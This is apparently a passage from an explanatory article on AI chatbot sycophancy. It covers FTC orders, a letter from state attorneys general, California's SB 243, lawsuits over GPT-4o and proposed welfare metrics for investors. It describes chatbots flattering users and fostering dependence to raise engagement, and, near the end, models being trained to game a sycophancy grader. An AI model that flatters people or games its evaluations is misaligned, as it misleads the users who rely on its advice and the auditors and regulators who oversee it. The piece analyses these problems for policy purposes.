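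Surveys can also mislead, because people who feel let down may not answer, and someone who ended a friendship on a chatbot's advice may defend the decision for years. The company would do better to combine the survey with other evidence, such as whether people finished what they set out to do.

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one widely available mode designed and tested for long-term well-being. People could choose this mode, and companies wouldn't have to change every conversation. A user could ask the chatbot to act as a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks alongside them, or a "coach" that challenges them. The coach would explain its objections, and the user could overrule it.

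Letting users choose between a coach and a concierge avoids much of the paternalism that people disliked when OpenAI made ChatGPT less warm. But as with ChatGPT's optional personalities, the users who most need a coach may choose the concierge. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that heavy-handed guidance can make people resist and use a product less. The proposal would therefore be more convincing with a trial showing that people keep using the coach after it tells them something unwelcome. If they did, a company with a retention target would have a selfish reason to offer it.

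Some existing features discourage longer use. OpenAI reminds people to take breaks during long sessions and has moved sensitive conversations to safer models. A break reminder may shorten a conversation without affecting whether the model agrees with everything the user says or whether the user returns the next day.

### What the law can reach

Regulators have asked for the records that would connect the links of the chain. On 11 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about chatbots that act as companions. It demanded information on how they:

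- make money from user engagement
- process what users write and generate answers
- develop and approve characters
- test for harm before and after release, and reduce it, especially for children
- tell users and parents about risks and about the data they collect
- enforce their own rules, including age limits
- use or share personal information from conversations

The first and fourth items matter most here because honest, detailed answers could show whether a company that wanted more engagement knew what its model was doing to people. But the FTC acted under Section 6(b), which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. These studies are also slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in 2029.

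State attorneys general addressed flattery more directly. In December 2025, dozens of them wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Character Technologies and Chai, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to testing for such outputs before release, letting independent auditors examine models and publish their findings without company approval, and notifying users exposed to harmful outputs. The letter isn't legally binding, but the states can sue under their consumer protection laws. The demand for OpenAI's records on sycophancy and retention followed in June.

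Those auditors would address the main weakness of the companies' own tests. The proposal to notify users is harder to carry out, because a company would first have to decide which of several billion answers were too agreeable.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to make clear that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. For users the operator knows are minors, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and the operator must take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

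None of this stops a chatbot from agreeing with people too readily. Legislators removed a provision that would have restricted rewards designed to increase engagement. The disclosure rule is also unlikely to help much with sycophancy, since a banner telling people they were talking to AI had no detectable effect in the warning-label experiment described earlier.

Lawsuits address motive more directly. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company had designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence and had rushed its release to beat competitors. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. In November 2025 seven more suits alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. These are allegations, but a court can order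 a company to hand over emails and test results that journalists only hear about.

Legal pressure has already led companies to change their products in ways that somewhat reduce engagement. In October 2025, after several families had sued it and regulators had asked questions, Character Technologies announced that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This was a large concession for a company built on such conversations. OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of the Raine lawsuit, and soon afterwards told investors that content restrictions had slightly reduced time spent.

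Both changes protect teenagers and focus on severe harm. An adult who loses their savings on a business that a chatbot praised would find it much harder to show what caused the loss, and might not think of suing. Companies can also settle before a judge rules on whether designing a chatbot for engagement is unlawful, as Character Technologies and Google agreed to do with several families in January 2026. The social media cases suggest that damages have to be very large before investors notice.

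### Reporting welfare to investors

Investors who see only user numbers can't tell whether a company grew by being useful. A prospectus could also report a sycophancy rate and the share of people who regret the advice they received. This might help because investors have a financial interest in knowing these figures. If a model keeps people by flattering them, the company may face lawsuits, a new law or a sudden rollback, so its user count is worth less than it looks.

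Investors could also ignore the figures, or treat them as a reason to want more sycophancy. If a company reported that sycophancy had fallen by half and daily users by 2% in the same quarter, some shareholders would ask it to bring the sycophancy back. They would be less likely to ask in public, though, and a written record of the trade-off would be awkward for any manager who agreed. The figures would also be useful to regulators, journalists and customers, even if no shareholder read them.

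OpenAI has shown that companies can produce such numbers. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, as Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported. That was about 1.2 million of just over 800 million weekly users.

A welfare measure can easily mislead by improving when nobody is better off. If those 1.2 million people remained just as attached while ChatGPT grew to 1.2 billion weekly users, their share would fall by a third, to 0.10%. The company could get a similar result by making its classifier stricter about what counts as attachment. A sycophancy rate can also fall just because people start asking more questions about cooking and fewer about their relationships.

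Some of these tricks are easy to prevent. Companies should publish the number of people as well as the share, report each subject separately, and, when they change methods, report results under both the old and new ones for at least a year. The SEC's guidance on user counts is already broadly consistent with these practices.

A company can also game a sycophancy measure more subtly, by training its model on it. Once a low sycophancy score helps sell shares, the company has a reason to reward whatever answers the grader rates well, and the score may improve faster than the model's advice. An auditor could draw a new random sample of real conversations each quarter, with users' consent, and judge it by a definition the company doesn't control. Managers would then find it easier to improve the score by making the model more honest than by tailoring it to the test.
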